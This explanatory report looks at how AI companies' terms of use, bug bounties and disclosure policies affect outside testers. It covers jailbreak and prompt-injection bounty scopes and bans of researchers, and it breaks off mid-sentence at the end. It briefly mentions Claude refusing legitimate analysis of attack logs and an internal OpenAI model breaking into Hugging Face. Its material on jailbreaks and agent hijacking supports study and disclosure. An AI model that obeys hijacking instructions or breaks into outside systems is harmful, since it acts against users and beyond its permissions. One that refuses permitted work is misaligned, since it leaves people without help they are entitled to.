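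Applicants have to email a description of their project, the models they want to test, the techniques they plan to use and a timeline. Approval generally takes five business days and is at OpenRouter's discretion. Without it, testers risk a ban by the provider, restrictions on particular models or the loss of their OpenRouter account. Losing the account would end their OpenRouter access to every company's models, including those whose makers had no objection to the testing.

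Services need OpenAI's review and approval before they can give third parties direct access to its models, so an intermediary that tolerated unauthorized testing might put its whole business at risk. Five days is a minor delay for a planned academic study, and in return OpenRouter coordinates with the providers so that they don't flag the account. The process is less suitable for someone who notices odd behaviour on the day of a model's release and wants to try variations on the prompt immediately. It also requires testers to list their techniques in advance, when they may not yet know which ones will work.

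### Reverse engineering, automation and rival products

Some clauses that companies wrote to protect their technology also restrict testers. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbids attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services, except where the law protects such attempts. OpenAI's usage policies also prohibit extracting "protected reasoning", presumably the hidden reasoning a model produces before it answers, through unauthorized access, reverse engineering or bypassing safeguards. Testers can still report that a model gave a bad answer, but they take a greater risk if they try to find out why, for example by probing whether the fault lies in the model or in a separate filter.

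Limits on automation make it harder to measure how often a failure occurs. OpenAI bans automatic extraction of output from ChatGPT and its other services for individuals. Its API is covered by separate business terms, and researchers can use it to send thousands of prompts by program. However, the model may behave differently there than in ChatGPT, which has its own instructions and filters. Midjourney prohibits automated tools for generating images and allows each user only one account. A researcher who follows its terms would have to type every prompt by hand, which is enough to find a disturbing image but makes it very slow to estimate how common such images are.

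All six companies restrict the use of their services or outputs to build competing products or train other models, though the details vary. OpenAI cites safety, since training another model on its outputs can transfer capabilities without the safeguards. Companies also have an obvious commercial reason. OpenAI explicitly allows evaluation and benchmarking, so a rival's researchers may compare their model with GPT. But its restrictions still apply if someone later supplies the evaluation outputs for training a substitute model. That could worry researchers who publish large collections of failed conversations, because other developers might train models on them. It is unclear from the text whether publishing such a collection counts as supplying it for that purpose.

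SpaceXSI's broader clause forbids users to help anyone develop products that compete with the company "directly or indirectly". Midjourney's current ban on developing competitive products is narrower than the ban in an earlier version of its terms. According to TokenizedHQ's *Are you looking for a history of the Midjourney Terms of Service?*, that version banned "competitive research", which could have covered an independent comparison of image generators.

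### Clauses aimed at copyright claims

An image generator may infringe copyright if it reproduces a film still or cartoon character almost exactly, and the simplest way to test for this is to ask it for one. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues argued that companies had begun using their terms to deter such testing. They cited Midjourney's warning to users who knowingly infringed someone's rights and cost the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

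Midjourney has since dropped that sentence. Its current terms prohibit using the service "to try to violate" others' intellectual property rights, and users who do so risk legal action or a permanent ban. The tone is milder, but the new clause covers any attempt, whether or not Midjourney loses money. The old threat applied only if the user knowingly infringed and the company lost money. An artist who tests whether Midjourney will copy her own work isn't trying to violate anyone else's rights. Someone who runs the same test on a film studio's characters is in a weaker position, even if the purpose is to expose the copying.

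According to Longpre and colleagues, Meta's licence for Llama 2, its 2023 model, ended a user's right to use the model if they used its outputs in intellectual property litigation. A user could therefore publish a finding that Llama 2 had copied a text, but could lose the licence by taking the evidence to court.

### Publishing the results

None of the six companies' terms described here generally bans publishing test results. OpenAI and SpaceXSI let users own the output, and Midjourney does so with some exceptions. Some clauses support disclosure. Meta requires people who build on Llama 4 to tell their users about any known dangers of the system, and it directs reports of problems with the model to a public GitHub page.

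A few narrower clauses could still cause trouble for someone who publishes:

- **Permission to use output.** SpaceXSI requires users to obtain permission when "using Output or SpaceXSI's name, logos, trademarks, or other brand elements". Taken literally, this could apply to a published Grok transcript. The sentence refers readers to the company's brand guidelines, however, so its main purpose is probably to control branding.
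- **Confidential previews.** An earlier business contract, xAI's *Terms of Service*, made non-public test versions confidential. A customer who found a flaw in one could have broken the contract by describing it.
- **Helping others to bypass safeguards.** Meta forbids users to "facilitate" the circumvention of Llama 4's safety measures. Publishing a working jailbreak might qualify, while publishing only the failure rate probably would not.
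- **Other people's images.** Midjourney prohibits reposting others' creations without their permission, which could hinder anyone compiling examples of its failures.

The terms therefore mainly restrict testing, and publication matters mostly because it can reveal that the tester broke the rules. This supports the claim that policies deter some people from testing, but gives little support to the claim that companies forbid users to discuss failures. Someone who encounters a fault in ordinary use can generally report it publicly without breaching any of these terms.

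### Strict terms and lax enforcement

In 2024, OpenAI's terms already prohibited much of what testers do, but Longpre and colleagues described its enforcement as often lax. Outsiders still publish failures of models with strict terms. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Mindgard showed that a simple prompt could make Grok produce sexual and violent images (Axios, *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026).

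A change in a policy's wording doesn't prove a change in practice. Anthropic may have acted on suspicion before its policy mentioned it, and Google may have made exceptions for scientific work before announcing that it could. Testers can't tell which company is safer to test by comparing policies, because a company with a strict policy may ban very few researchers and one with vague terms may ban many.

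Lax enforcement also gives testers no contractual right to continue. OpenAI states in its terms that failing to enforce a provision doesn't waive its right to enforce it later. A researcher who has tested its models for years without trouble could still lose an account over the next experiment, even if the terms haven't changed.

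## What bug-bounty and disclosure terms accept, pay for and keep confidential

A tester who doesn't want to rely on lax enforcement can look for permission in a company's vulnerability disclosure policy or bug bounty terms. These are much more useful to someone who has found a security flaw in the company's software than to someone who has found that its chatbot gives dangerous answers.

### What 264 AI companies accept

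Piao and colleagues drew their sample of 264 vendors from product lists that the market research firm Gartner keeps for nine AI categories. The sample includes OpenAI, Google, and makers of coding assistants and data-science platforms, but excludes companies that only put a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, the team checked the main bounty platforms, the standard file where websites list security contacts, and web search results.

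The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 vendors (36%). Another 21 gave only a contact address, about 16% had a disclosure policy that offered no money, and 40% ran a bug bounty.

The team then split the 168 available documents into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour, and searched them for passages about AI. Only 48 vendors, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI risks, in a total of 422 passages. Two researchers independently coded a random 100 of these and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82). The paper's first author coded the rest.

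The policies placed an AI flaw in or out of scope 140 times. The rates for some of the main types were:

| Type of flaw | Mentions | In scope | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a security goal, such as access to another customer's data | 32 | 29 | 91% |
| Model extraction (stealing a model by querying it) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
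| Jailbreak | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The acceptance rates are shares of mentions in policies, not of all vendors. The 27% for jailbreaks represents three vendors that explicitly accepted them, about 1% of the sample, and one more acceptance among the 11 mentions would raise the rate by nine points. For hallucination, the paper's introduction gives 17%, but the counts support the 14% in its results. The higher figure may come from dividing the one acceptance by the six exclusions.

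Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 vendors proactive because their policies make some provision for AI reports. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encouraged such reports and explained what they wanted. Another 29, such as Apple and Amazon, mostly just added AI products or flaws to existing lists. The remaining eight, including OpenAI at the time, directed reports of AI problems to an unpaid channel such as a web form.

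The 115 silent vendors had some way to report security flaws but didn't mention AI. Such vendors may still fix AI flaws, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor did when it patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code through its agent. The other 103 vendors are labelled "restrictive", which is a little misleading because only seven of them explicitly refused AI reports. The remaining 96 had no channel for reports of any kind.

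### Technical policies, public harms

The study also compared the policies with public AI incidents and academic research. The team took entries in the AI Incident Database up to December 2024 and linked 320 of them to 47 of the vendors. They also used hundreds of papers from four major security conferences.

Policies and papers both focused on technical flaws, such as prompt injection and model theft. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents and misinformation for another 15%, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about these content problems. OpenAI appeared in 26% of the misinformation cases, the largest share of any company, and its policy put such issues "strictly out of scope".

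The paper's introduction slightly overstates the case when it says that most public incidents concern content safety. The two content categories add up to 41%, and another passage gives 47%. Some of the mismatch also comes from where the team looked. Journalists are likely to cover a chatbot that insults people, but a company can fix a security hole before they hear of it. Papers at security conferences are naturally about security. Even so, the incidents show that people outside the companies often notice content failures, and few vendors had a formal channel for reporting them.

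Vendors were also slow to update their policies. The team found no mention of AI before 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the sample explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Vendors may have accepted some AI reports earlier under their general rules.

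### Why vendors leave behaviour out

When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in 2023, it asked people to report model safety issues through a separate form. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company explained that these issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A programmer can fix a flaw that exposes customers' payment details and check that the fix worked, but nobody can do the same for a model's tendency to invent court cases. If OpenAI paid for every report of an invented case, it could spend a great deal on accurate reports without getting closer to a fix.

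This is the best-known reason, but only two of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied gave it. Eight excluded flaws without a demonstrated impact, and seven said the supposed attack was the model working as expected. Five cited failures that nobody could reliably reproduce, and four accepted the risk as low. In the vendors' favour, Piao and colleagues note that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop correcting the spelling of abusive text.

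In its policy, Google also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first point is persuasive when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but much weaker when the answer helps the user poison somebody else. It also doesn't fit a case like Allan Brooks's, where the chatbot harmed the user.

These are mostly reasons not to pay for a report, but a company could still record it. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track content problems through a dedicated channel and share enough data for outside researchers to study the harm. They do not ask vendors to bring these problems into scope.

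### What falls outside the scope

An out-of-scope finding normally earns nothing and may leave the finder without the policy's legal protection. Safe-harbour clauses, which promise this protection, appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others, but they may cover only testing the company has invited.

Apple's software licences forbid reverse engineering, but the *Terms and Conditions* for its security bounty waive that ban only for "in-scope actions" during good-faith research. A participant who exceeds the scope loses the waiver.

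Anthropic's position is less clear. Its public bug bounty on HackerOne excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. The company will "generally presume" good faith if researchers follow its policy, but someone who jailbreaks Claude can't be sure this covers them. In the same policy, Anthropic asks people who encounter jailbreaks to email enough detail to replicate them. Because its usage policy bans unauthorized jailbreaking, a cautious tester might want written permission before collecting that evidence.

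Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists a different email address for jailbreaks and other safety issues. Both addresses may well work, but someone with one worrying transcript has to guess which team will read it.

Nobody knows how much scope changes what people look for. Piao and colleagues studied the wording of policies, not the reports vendors received, and call for research that compares the two. Many jailbreakers work out of curiosity and would probably continue without pay. Money is more likely to matter for slow work, such as running the same medical question thousands of times to measure how often the answer is dangerous. A freelancer who needs to earn money from a month's testing has good reason to look for software flaws instead.

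### What the largest companies pay for

OpenAI now runs separate public bounties for security and safety. In November 2026 it raised the rewards for security. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoint of the reward range for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for good reports and loyal participants can bring the total to $172,000. These rewards are only for vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software, so a researcher who shows that ChatGPT encourages delusions doesn't qualify for them.

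In March, OpenAI (2026) launched its safety bounty for some of the problems that are neither security vulnerabilities nor just bad answers. It focuses on agents, which are AI systems that take actions for a user. One such risk is that an attacker hides instructions in a web page that make a victim's agent leak the victim's data.

Two other categories protect the company more directly. One covers ways to evade account bans and controls on automation, and the other leaks of proprietary information, including information about a model's reasoning. OpenAI invites reports of these reasoning leaks even though its usage policy otherwise prohibits extracting protected reasoning.

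The public safety bounty still excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may make exceptions for other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". That condition would rule out many failures in chatbot behaviour, for the same reason OpenAI gave in 2023.

The top reward for a safety report is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek, and the report has to include recommended fixes. The maximum for an ordinary critical vulnerability is $30,000, four times as much. That is a fairer comparison than the record $172,000, which is 23 times the safety maximum but which few security researchers will ever earn. Some difference is reasonable, since one software flaw could expose millions of accounts.

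For attacks that hijack an agent, OpenAI also requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time. This spares its staff from chasing flukes, but excludes some attacks that would work well in practice. If an attack succeeds one time in ten and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in seven attempts is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

An attacker who can send the same booby-trapped message to thousands of people doesn't need a 50% success rate.

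Anthropic simplified its security reporting in May 2026 by closing its unpaid disclosure programme to new reports and sending researchers to its paid bounty (Anthropic, 2026). The bounty covers the company's infrastructure and code, so the change did little for people with evidence of bad model behaviour.

Google and Microsoft were among the vendors that gave researchers the most guidance when Piao and colleagues collected their policies in 2025. Google had a separate reward programme for abuse risks and explained how it weighed their impact and probability. Microsoft published a severity table for AI flaws and had updated its AI terms more often than any other vendor, mainly to refine its rewards. Microsoft's definition of one type of attack required an input that produces a "deterministic, but highly unexpected" output. An input that only occasionally produces a dangerous answer would not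 meet that definition. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* that Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers, but that total doesn't separate payments for AI flaws from other bounties.

Of the 33 bounties for which Piao and colleagues found public reward information on AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No vendor paid more for an AI flaw than for its most serious conventional flaws. These figures exclude the many behavioural failures that earn nothing, because vendors publish rewards only for flaws they accept.

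The Effective Altruism Forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises the programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as "too narrow in scope and ambition". It suggests that companies could use a wider range of reports to improve future safeguards, or even to pause the release of a dangerous model. A report can be useful for these purposes even if it doesn't lead to a patch. But a bounty programme would still need a rule for deciding which findings are new and serious enough to pay for, and this is harder to decide for model behaviour than for software.

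### Jailbreak bounties by invitation

Companies pay for some jailbreaks, mostly through programmes that outsiders have to apply to join. They are most interested in *universal* jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across a whole range of forbidden questions.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. It offered $25,000 to the first person to get GPT‑5 to answer all ten with a single prompt, without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. Applicants had about three weeks to submit their background and a 150-word plan, and OpenAI chose whom to admit.

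Successful applicants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". OpenAI had good reason to keep the prompts and completions secret, since they could have helped someone make a weapon. Secrecy about findings and communications is harder to justify on safety grounds. GPT-5 was already in public use, and a participant could have disclosed that its safeguards had failed, or how long OpenAI took to respond, without revealing the method. The agreement, as the page describes it, would keep even those facts confidential, so the absence of published jailbreaks from this bounty is not evidence that the safeguards held.

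Confidentiality is easier to defend when the system isn't public yet. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks against a safeguard it had not deployed. Participants got early access and tested the safeguard in a controlled environment, so Anthropic could fix weaknesses before customers relied on it. A later invitation-only programme tested the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025.

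At the same time, Anthropic began to accept reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public forums, if the jailbreaks drew out information about biological threats. It announced this in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. People can report a jailbreak they didn't invent, and they don't have to keep secret what is already public. This at least gives forum users a reason to tell the company what they have seen.

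### When a finder may publish

A public bounty can also restrict publication. Apple pays researchers for a flaw in one of its platforms only if they tell nobody else until it has released an update and published a security advisory. This makes sense for software, because early publication would expose users who can't yet protect themselves. If an AI company applied the same rule to a model's flattery or invented facts, researchers might have to wait forever, because no update may ever fix the problem completely.

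Many vendors give no guidance on disclosure. Piao and colleagues found disclosure rules in 56% of the policies that mentioned AI and 50% of the others. About two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI gave a timeline for responding to reports, against 31% of the others, but researchers can't tell from a response timeline when they may publish.

OpenAI requires people who report security incidents through its encrypted form to share the information "unconditionally". The company doesn't explain the word on the page where it appears. It may only mean that OpenAI can use the information freely, but it could also discourage people from attaching a publication deadline.

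### The flood of AI-written reports

In 2026, bounty programmes received a surge of reports from people using AI to look for flaws. Some of the reports described bugs that didn't exist, but checking them still takes time. If each report takes an hour to review and one in four is real, reviewers spend four hours for each real flaw. If only one in twenty is real, they spend twenty hours, and the person who reported the flaw waits longer.

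Apple responded in June by limiting how many new reports a researcher can have open at once and introducing a 30-day cool-off period, as 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* describes. Researchers can ask for a higher limit. Apple can remove people from the bounty for repeatedly sending false or ineligible reports, including AI-generated ones that no human has validated. In its reporting guidelines, Apple asks for a working exploit and tells researchers to avoid lengthy AI-written descriptions.

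The limit also stopped at least one serious researcher. Bynario, a seven-person security start-up, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in Apple's macOS in three weeks, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). Its findings included a chain of flaws that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Apple's system blocked further submissions after Bynario had reported five bugs that year. Apple contacted Bynario and began reviewing the findings after the *Financial Times* looked into the case.

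AI-assisted reports can be very good. Apple credited researchers who had used tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and others with helping to find flaws that it fixed. A filter based on how many reports someone sends will therefore block some people because their tools help them find many real flaws.

From July 27, GitHub split its bug bounty into a public programme and an invited one for researchers with a proven track record (GitHub, 2026). It now pays $10,000 for a critical flaw reported through the public programme and at least $30,000 for one reported through the invited programme. The public reward was previously $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).

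Researchers can qualify for the invited programme with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. Newcomers can send up to four reports while they establish a record. GitHub argues that this leaves enough room for a newcomer with a genuine finding, which seems right for someone who has found one clear flaw. But the newcomer earns a third or less of what an established researcher would get for the same critical bug.

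Cuts to rewards may not last. Google cut its rewards for Chrome browser flaws in May 2026, then raised some of them in October. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* that the base reward for one common class of flaw quadrupled to $2,000.

Apple's and GitHub's new limits concern software flaws, so they have little direct effect on reports about chatbots' behaviour. If AI companies adopted similar limits, a cap on the number of reports would hardly matter to someone like Brooks, who had a single episode to report, but a requirement for a working exploit would exclude him because he had a month-long conversation instead.

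### How Transluce handles the two kinds of flaw

The nonprofit evaluator Transluce wrote its disclosure policy from a tester's perspective. When it warns a developer in advance about a security vulnerability, it can agree to extend its usual 60-day limit if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. It may also tell other companies whose models might have the same weakness.

For behavioural flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer any advance notice. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. If it found that a companion chatbot engages in sexual grooming of children, which Transluce classes as a behavioural flaw, parents could act on the finding the same day, and it would give an attacker little help.

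OpenAI is unlikely to reward a report of a flaw that has no discrete fix, while Transluce treats the lack of such a fix as a reason to publish without waiting.

Under this approach, developers can't know in advance whether Transluce will warn them about a behavioural flaw. Without a warning, they can't point out mistakes in the evaluation before Transluce publishes it. Transluce withholds details that would mainly help attackers, such as instructions for making dangerous materials. It may also withhold some test prompts so it can check later whether the developer has fixed the wider problem or only blocked the published examples.

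Transluce also makes an exception to its policy when a developer offers privileged access to its systems in exchange for a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement then takes priority over the policy. Transluce promises to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows, but the developer could still influence what the public learns.

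## Reported cases of account bans, warnings and reprisals

An organisation like Transluce can negotiate an agreement with a developer before testing. Most people who find faults in AI models have no such agreement, and they learn how a company applies its rules when the company acts against them. The most detailed accounts of this concern Midjourney and its image generator.

### Two flaws in Midjourney

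In December 2023, Reid Southen, a concept artist who has worked on films such as *The Matrix Resurrections*, tried an early release of Midjourney's version 6 and found that short prompts could produce near-copies of film stills. He posted examples on X. He later told VentureBeat that Midjourney banned him within eight hours. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who later worked with him, wrote that the company had also wiped Southen's history. Marcus called this retaliation.

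Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned both. He put his total loss at nearly $300. Marcus and Southen write in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* that, just before Christmas, the company also added its clause against trying to violate other people's intellectual property. They include no explanation from Midjourney for any of the bans.

The bans didn't stop the finding from spreading. Other users reproduced the general problem within two days of the first report. Marcus and Southen collected hundreds of images of recognisable characters in two weeks. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published their article in January 2024. They got similar results from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's Bing, and they mention no ban there.

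Almost everything known about these bans comes from Southen and Marcus. The first ban came so soon after Southen's posts that it is natural to suspect retaliation, but the later two may simply have enforced a limit of one account per user. Midjourney has that limit now, and if it already did in 2023, it could have closed his new accounts regardless of what he published from them.

Tim Boucher, an independent researcher in Canada, found a different fault in version 6 a few weeks later. He was illustrating a book when the model produced nude images, which he hadn't asked for and Midjourney's rules prohibit. He saw no good way to report this privately. He told Thalen, in *Midjourney wants people to flag inappropriate AI art*, that Midjourney had one email address, for billing, and sent users with other problems to a chat server with about 17 million members. Boucher wrote about the flaw on the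 blogging site Medium instead.

Midjourney took no action against him for about two weeks. Then the news site The Debrief tested the model with his help and published a story on February 1, 2024. Midjourney banned him within 24 hours. It gave no reason and did not respond to the site's questions, according to The Debrief's *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney’s Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform*. Thalen's outlet, the Daily Dot, then opened its own account and got the same kind of images, so the flaw remained after the ban.

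Midjourney acknowledged in its guidelines that ordinary prompts would occasionally produce such images, and asked users to "self-police" by deleting them immediately. This is a sensible way to stop the images spreading, but it also destroys the evidence that the model failed.

Most of this account comes from Boucher himself. On his website, he wrote that the press coverage "presumably" led to the ban. But some months later, in a statement to the US Copyright Office supporting legal protection for testers, he presented the link as a fact.

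Midjourney had reacted just as fast to people who weren't reporting a fault. In 2023 Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, made 50 fake images of Donald Trump's arrest and imprisonment. The images spread widely, and Higgins said the company banned him within a day, according to the Washington Examiner. Midjourney also banned the satirist Justin Brown over fake photographs of politicians cheating on their spouses, which he had made to warn people about AI, according to PetaPixel's *Artist Banned by Midjourney Over Fake ‘Photos’ of Cheating Politicians* (2023).

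Midjourney had good reason to prohibit pictures like Brown's, whatever his purpose. Together, the four cases suggest that the company acted quickly once embarrassing images drew attention. It may have cared little whether the person who made them was criticising it.

### Unnamed suspensions and a charge of hacking

Much less detail is available about other AI companies. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, and they called Midjourney the "most prolific". For the first three, they don't name the researchers or describe the tests, the reasons given or the outcomes.

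Their paper also states more broadly that companies had suspended researchers without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. It cites only Marcus and Southen's article for this, and Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors. The complaint also appears in VentureBeat, but all three sources depend largely on his experience, so they do not confirm it independently. The unnamed suspensions could still be real and serious. Researchers who hope to get their accounts back have good reason to stay anonymous, but anonymity also prevents anyone from checking whether the company had another reason to suspend them.

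OpenAI also banned and later reinstated Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker who spotted X's change of terms. Pliny openly tries to defeat safeguards, so the ban is easier to understand than the reinstatement. The company may tolerate some well-known jailbreakers because their work is useful, or because banning them causes more trouble than it prevents. An unknown tester who did the same thing would not be helped by either reason.

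*The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and submitted exhibits that showed OpenAI's software reproducing articles almost word for word. When OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case, it described the newspaper's testing as "hacking". The newspaper's lead lawyer replied that it had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying. Both sides in the lawsuit had an interest in how the testing looked.

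OpenAI could fairly ask how often an ordinary user would see such copying. Marcus and Southen describe the exhibits as proof that it can happen, which leaves open how often it does. But "hacking" suggests a crime, and a lone researcher might take the accusation more seriously than a newspaper with a legal team. The accusation could not have hidden this finding, because the newspaper had already put the evidence in its complaint.

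### Bans for research that used a model as a tool

Other people have lost accounts while studying something other than model failures. Their cases are weaker evidence on whether companies punish reports of those failures, but they show how companies' filters treat work that resembles an attack.

In October 2026 a security researcher who posts as log4j used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to reverse engineer the software in a 2025 Samsung television, which means taking it apart to work out how it operates. On October 23, two days after publishing the work, log4j reported that OpenAI had closed the account for "cyber abuse", along with about $500 of credit. The researcher said they had never used the account to find or exploit vulnerabilities.

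VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) lists a user who reported on October 12 that OpenAI had banned a four-year-old account, and a developer who got a warning in early November after a security review of their own code. OpenAI has not said how many accounts it restricted. One of its engineers, Tarun Gogineni, wrote on October 26 that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". He added that OpenAI didn't prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem (Koebler, *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, 2026).

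log4j got the account back after 11 days. The evidence is a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it, described in 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal. The article treats the apology as permission for all non-malicious reverse engineering. That reads too much into it, since the email didn't mention reverse engineering or any change of policy.

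The ban also did not stop coverage of the research. Two days later, *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio* (Borja, 2026) reported log4j's claim that the televisions collect sound and screenshots for advertising.

Users of Anthropic's Claude Code complained of refusals in the same weeks, though VPNLab.io found no reports of bans there. A refusal is much less serious than a ban because it stops only one task, but it can still push people towards running models themselves. Matt Brown, a security researcher who analyses household devices, said he was buying hardware to do this because the large companies' rules kept changing without warning. He had already used a downloadable model, GLM 5.3, to find hidden commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank.

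After an internal OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Claude. According to 凤凰网, Claude refused much of the work because its safeguards treated the attack logs as an attack. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2 on their own machines and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,000 actions. A customer without their skill and hardware might have given up.

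Appeals by the same person can have different outcomes. On OpenAI's developer forum, a security tester with 12 years' experience described using Codex to build red-teaming tools and demonstrate vulnerabilities to customers. The tester, rfrisch, wrote in *Security researcher warned for cyber abuse* that OpenAI had lifted a first warning for cyber abuse after an appeal but upheld a second. The tester said they had permission to test all the systems involved and didn't know what had triggered the warning. Someone replied asking for a support ticket number.

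rfrisch kept the account, so this was a milder penalty than log4j's. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* explains that the company typically sends warnings when activity "raises concerns" about compliance, which is a lower bar than an established breach. But a tester who has already lost one appeal may reasonably worry about what a third warning will bring. Verified access might spare professionals like rfrisch such warnings.

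Mark Russo, a mobile app developer, uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to his Google Drive without knowing that it contained child sexual abuse images. Google suspended his accounts and told him that the material severely violated its policies and might be illegal. He reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which eventually led to its removal. He couldn't get into his accounts for months and called the ban "devastating", according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*.

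Google had stronger grounds for acting immediately than the companies in the other cases did. Few people would want it to leave such images in place while it investigated why someone had them. Russo also seems to have learned what the dataset contained from Google's suspension message. The months of lost access are harder to justify, because by then he had reported the material himself. The next person who finds something similar may decide it is safer to delete it quietly than to tell anyone.

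### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026, a report of a jailbreak led to a penalty for Anthropic. The company had just released Claude Fable 5, which used the same underlying model as its more restricted Mythos 5 but had extra safeguards, particularly against hacking. Amazon found a way past some of them. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alarmed the Trump administration, which was also concerned about Chinese access to Mythos.

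On June 12, Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States. Mitchell (2026) explained in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that the company suspended the models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

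Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. It said the demonstration it had reviewed uncovered a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also denied that anyone had found a universal jailbreak for Fable. Two days after the announcement, 54 security professionals asked the government to lift the order and to use an "open, scientific and transparent process" to assess AI risks in future, according to *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026). The number of signatories later rose to nearly 150.

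Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen a copy of the findings, said they concerned prompts meant for defensive work. People familiar with Amazon's concerns said the jailbreak let Fable write proofs of concept, small programs that show a vulnerability is real. Defenders use these to understand and fix flaws, but attackers can use them too.

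Anthropic had a commercial reason to call the problem minor, and some signatories worked for companies that sell security products. But Stamos and Moussouris made specific claims that other experts could check against Amazon's findings if those findings became public. Administration officials personally attacked a well-known bug hunter whom Anthropic had brought in to assess Amazon's concerns, portraying the researcher as a "radical Democrat".

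The government then relented. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts. The suspension had lasted nearly three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

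Before June, an AI company that learned of a jailbreak could expect some embarrassment and the work of fixing it. Now officials might also take the product off the market, which gives the company a stronger reason to hear about flaws early. Amazon found the jailbreak without a bounty or an invitation, so discouraging reports would not have protected Anthropic. A company that receives a report first at least has time to fix the flaw or prepare evidence that it is minor.

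The same risk gives a company more reason for secrecy once it has received a report. It might ask for longer embargoes and broader confidentiality agreements, or avoid written descriptions that make a flaw sound worse than it is. It could also remove useful abilities from its models, which security experts told Axios they feared. Moussouris argued that any fix for the Fable problem would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic holds that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, a government that treats any jailbreak as grounds for withdrawal could withdraw every model.

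How companies have responded is unknown. The clearinghouse that the US government was setting up in June may be an early test. It would probably sort reports of jailbreaks and other flaws. It would also give testers a place to report a weakness that affects several companies. But the companies will be wary of cooperating if a report sent there can lead to another export order.

The episode also made Fable look unusually unsafe to anyone comparing models by their headlines. Millions of people could read that it had a dangerous jailbreak, while the similar abilities that Anthropic and Stamos described in other models got far less attention.

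### Retaliation, ordinary enforcement or a mistake

A ban that comes soon after a critical post looks like punishment for the post, but coincidence will produce some of these. Suppose a company's filter wrongly bans 100 people in a month who use its model for security work, and each of them posts about that work once a week. If the bans fall at random, the share that come within two days of a post is

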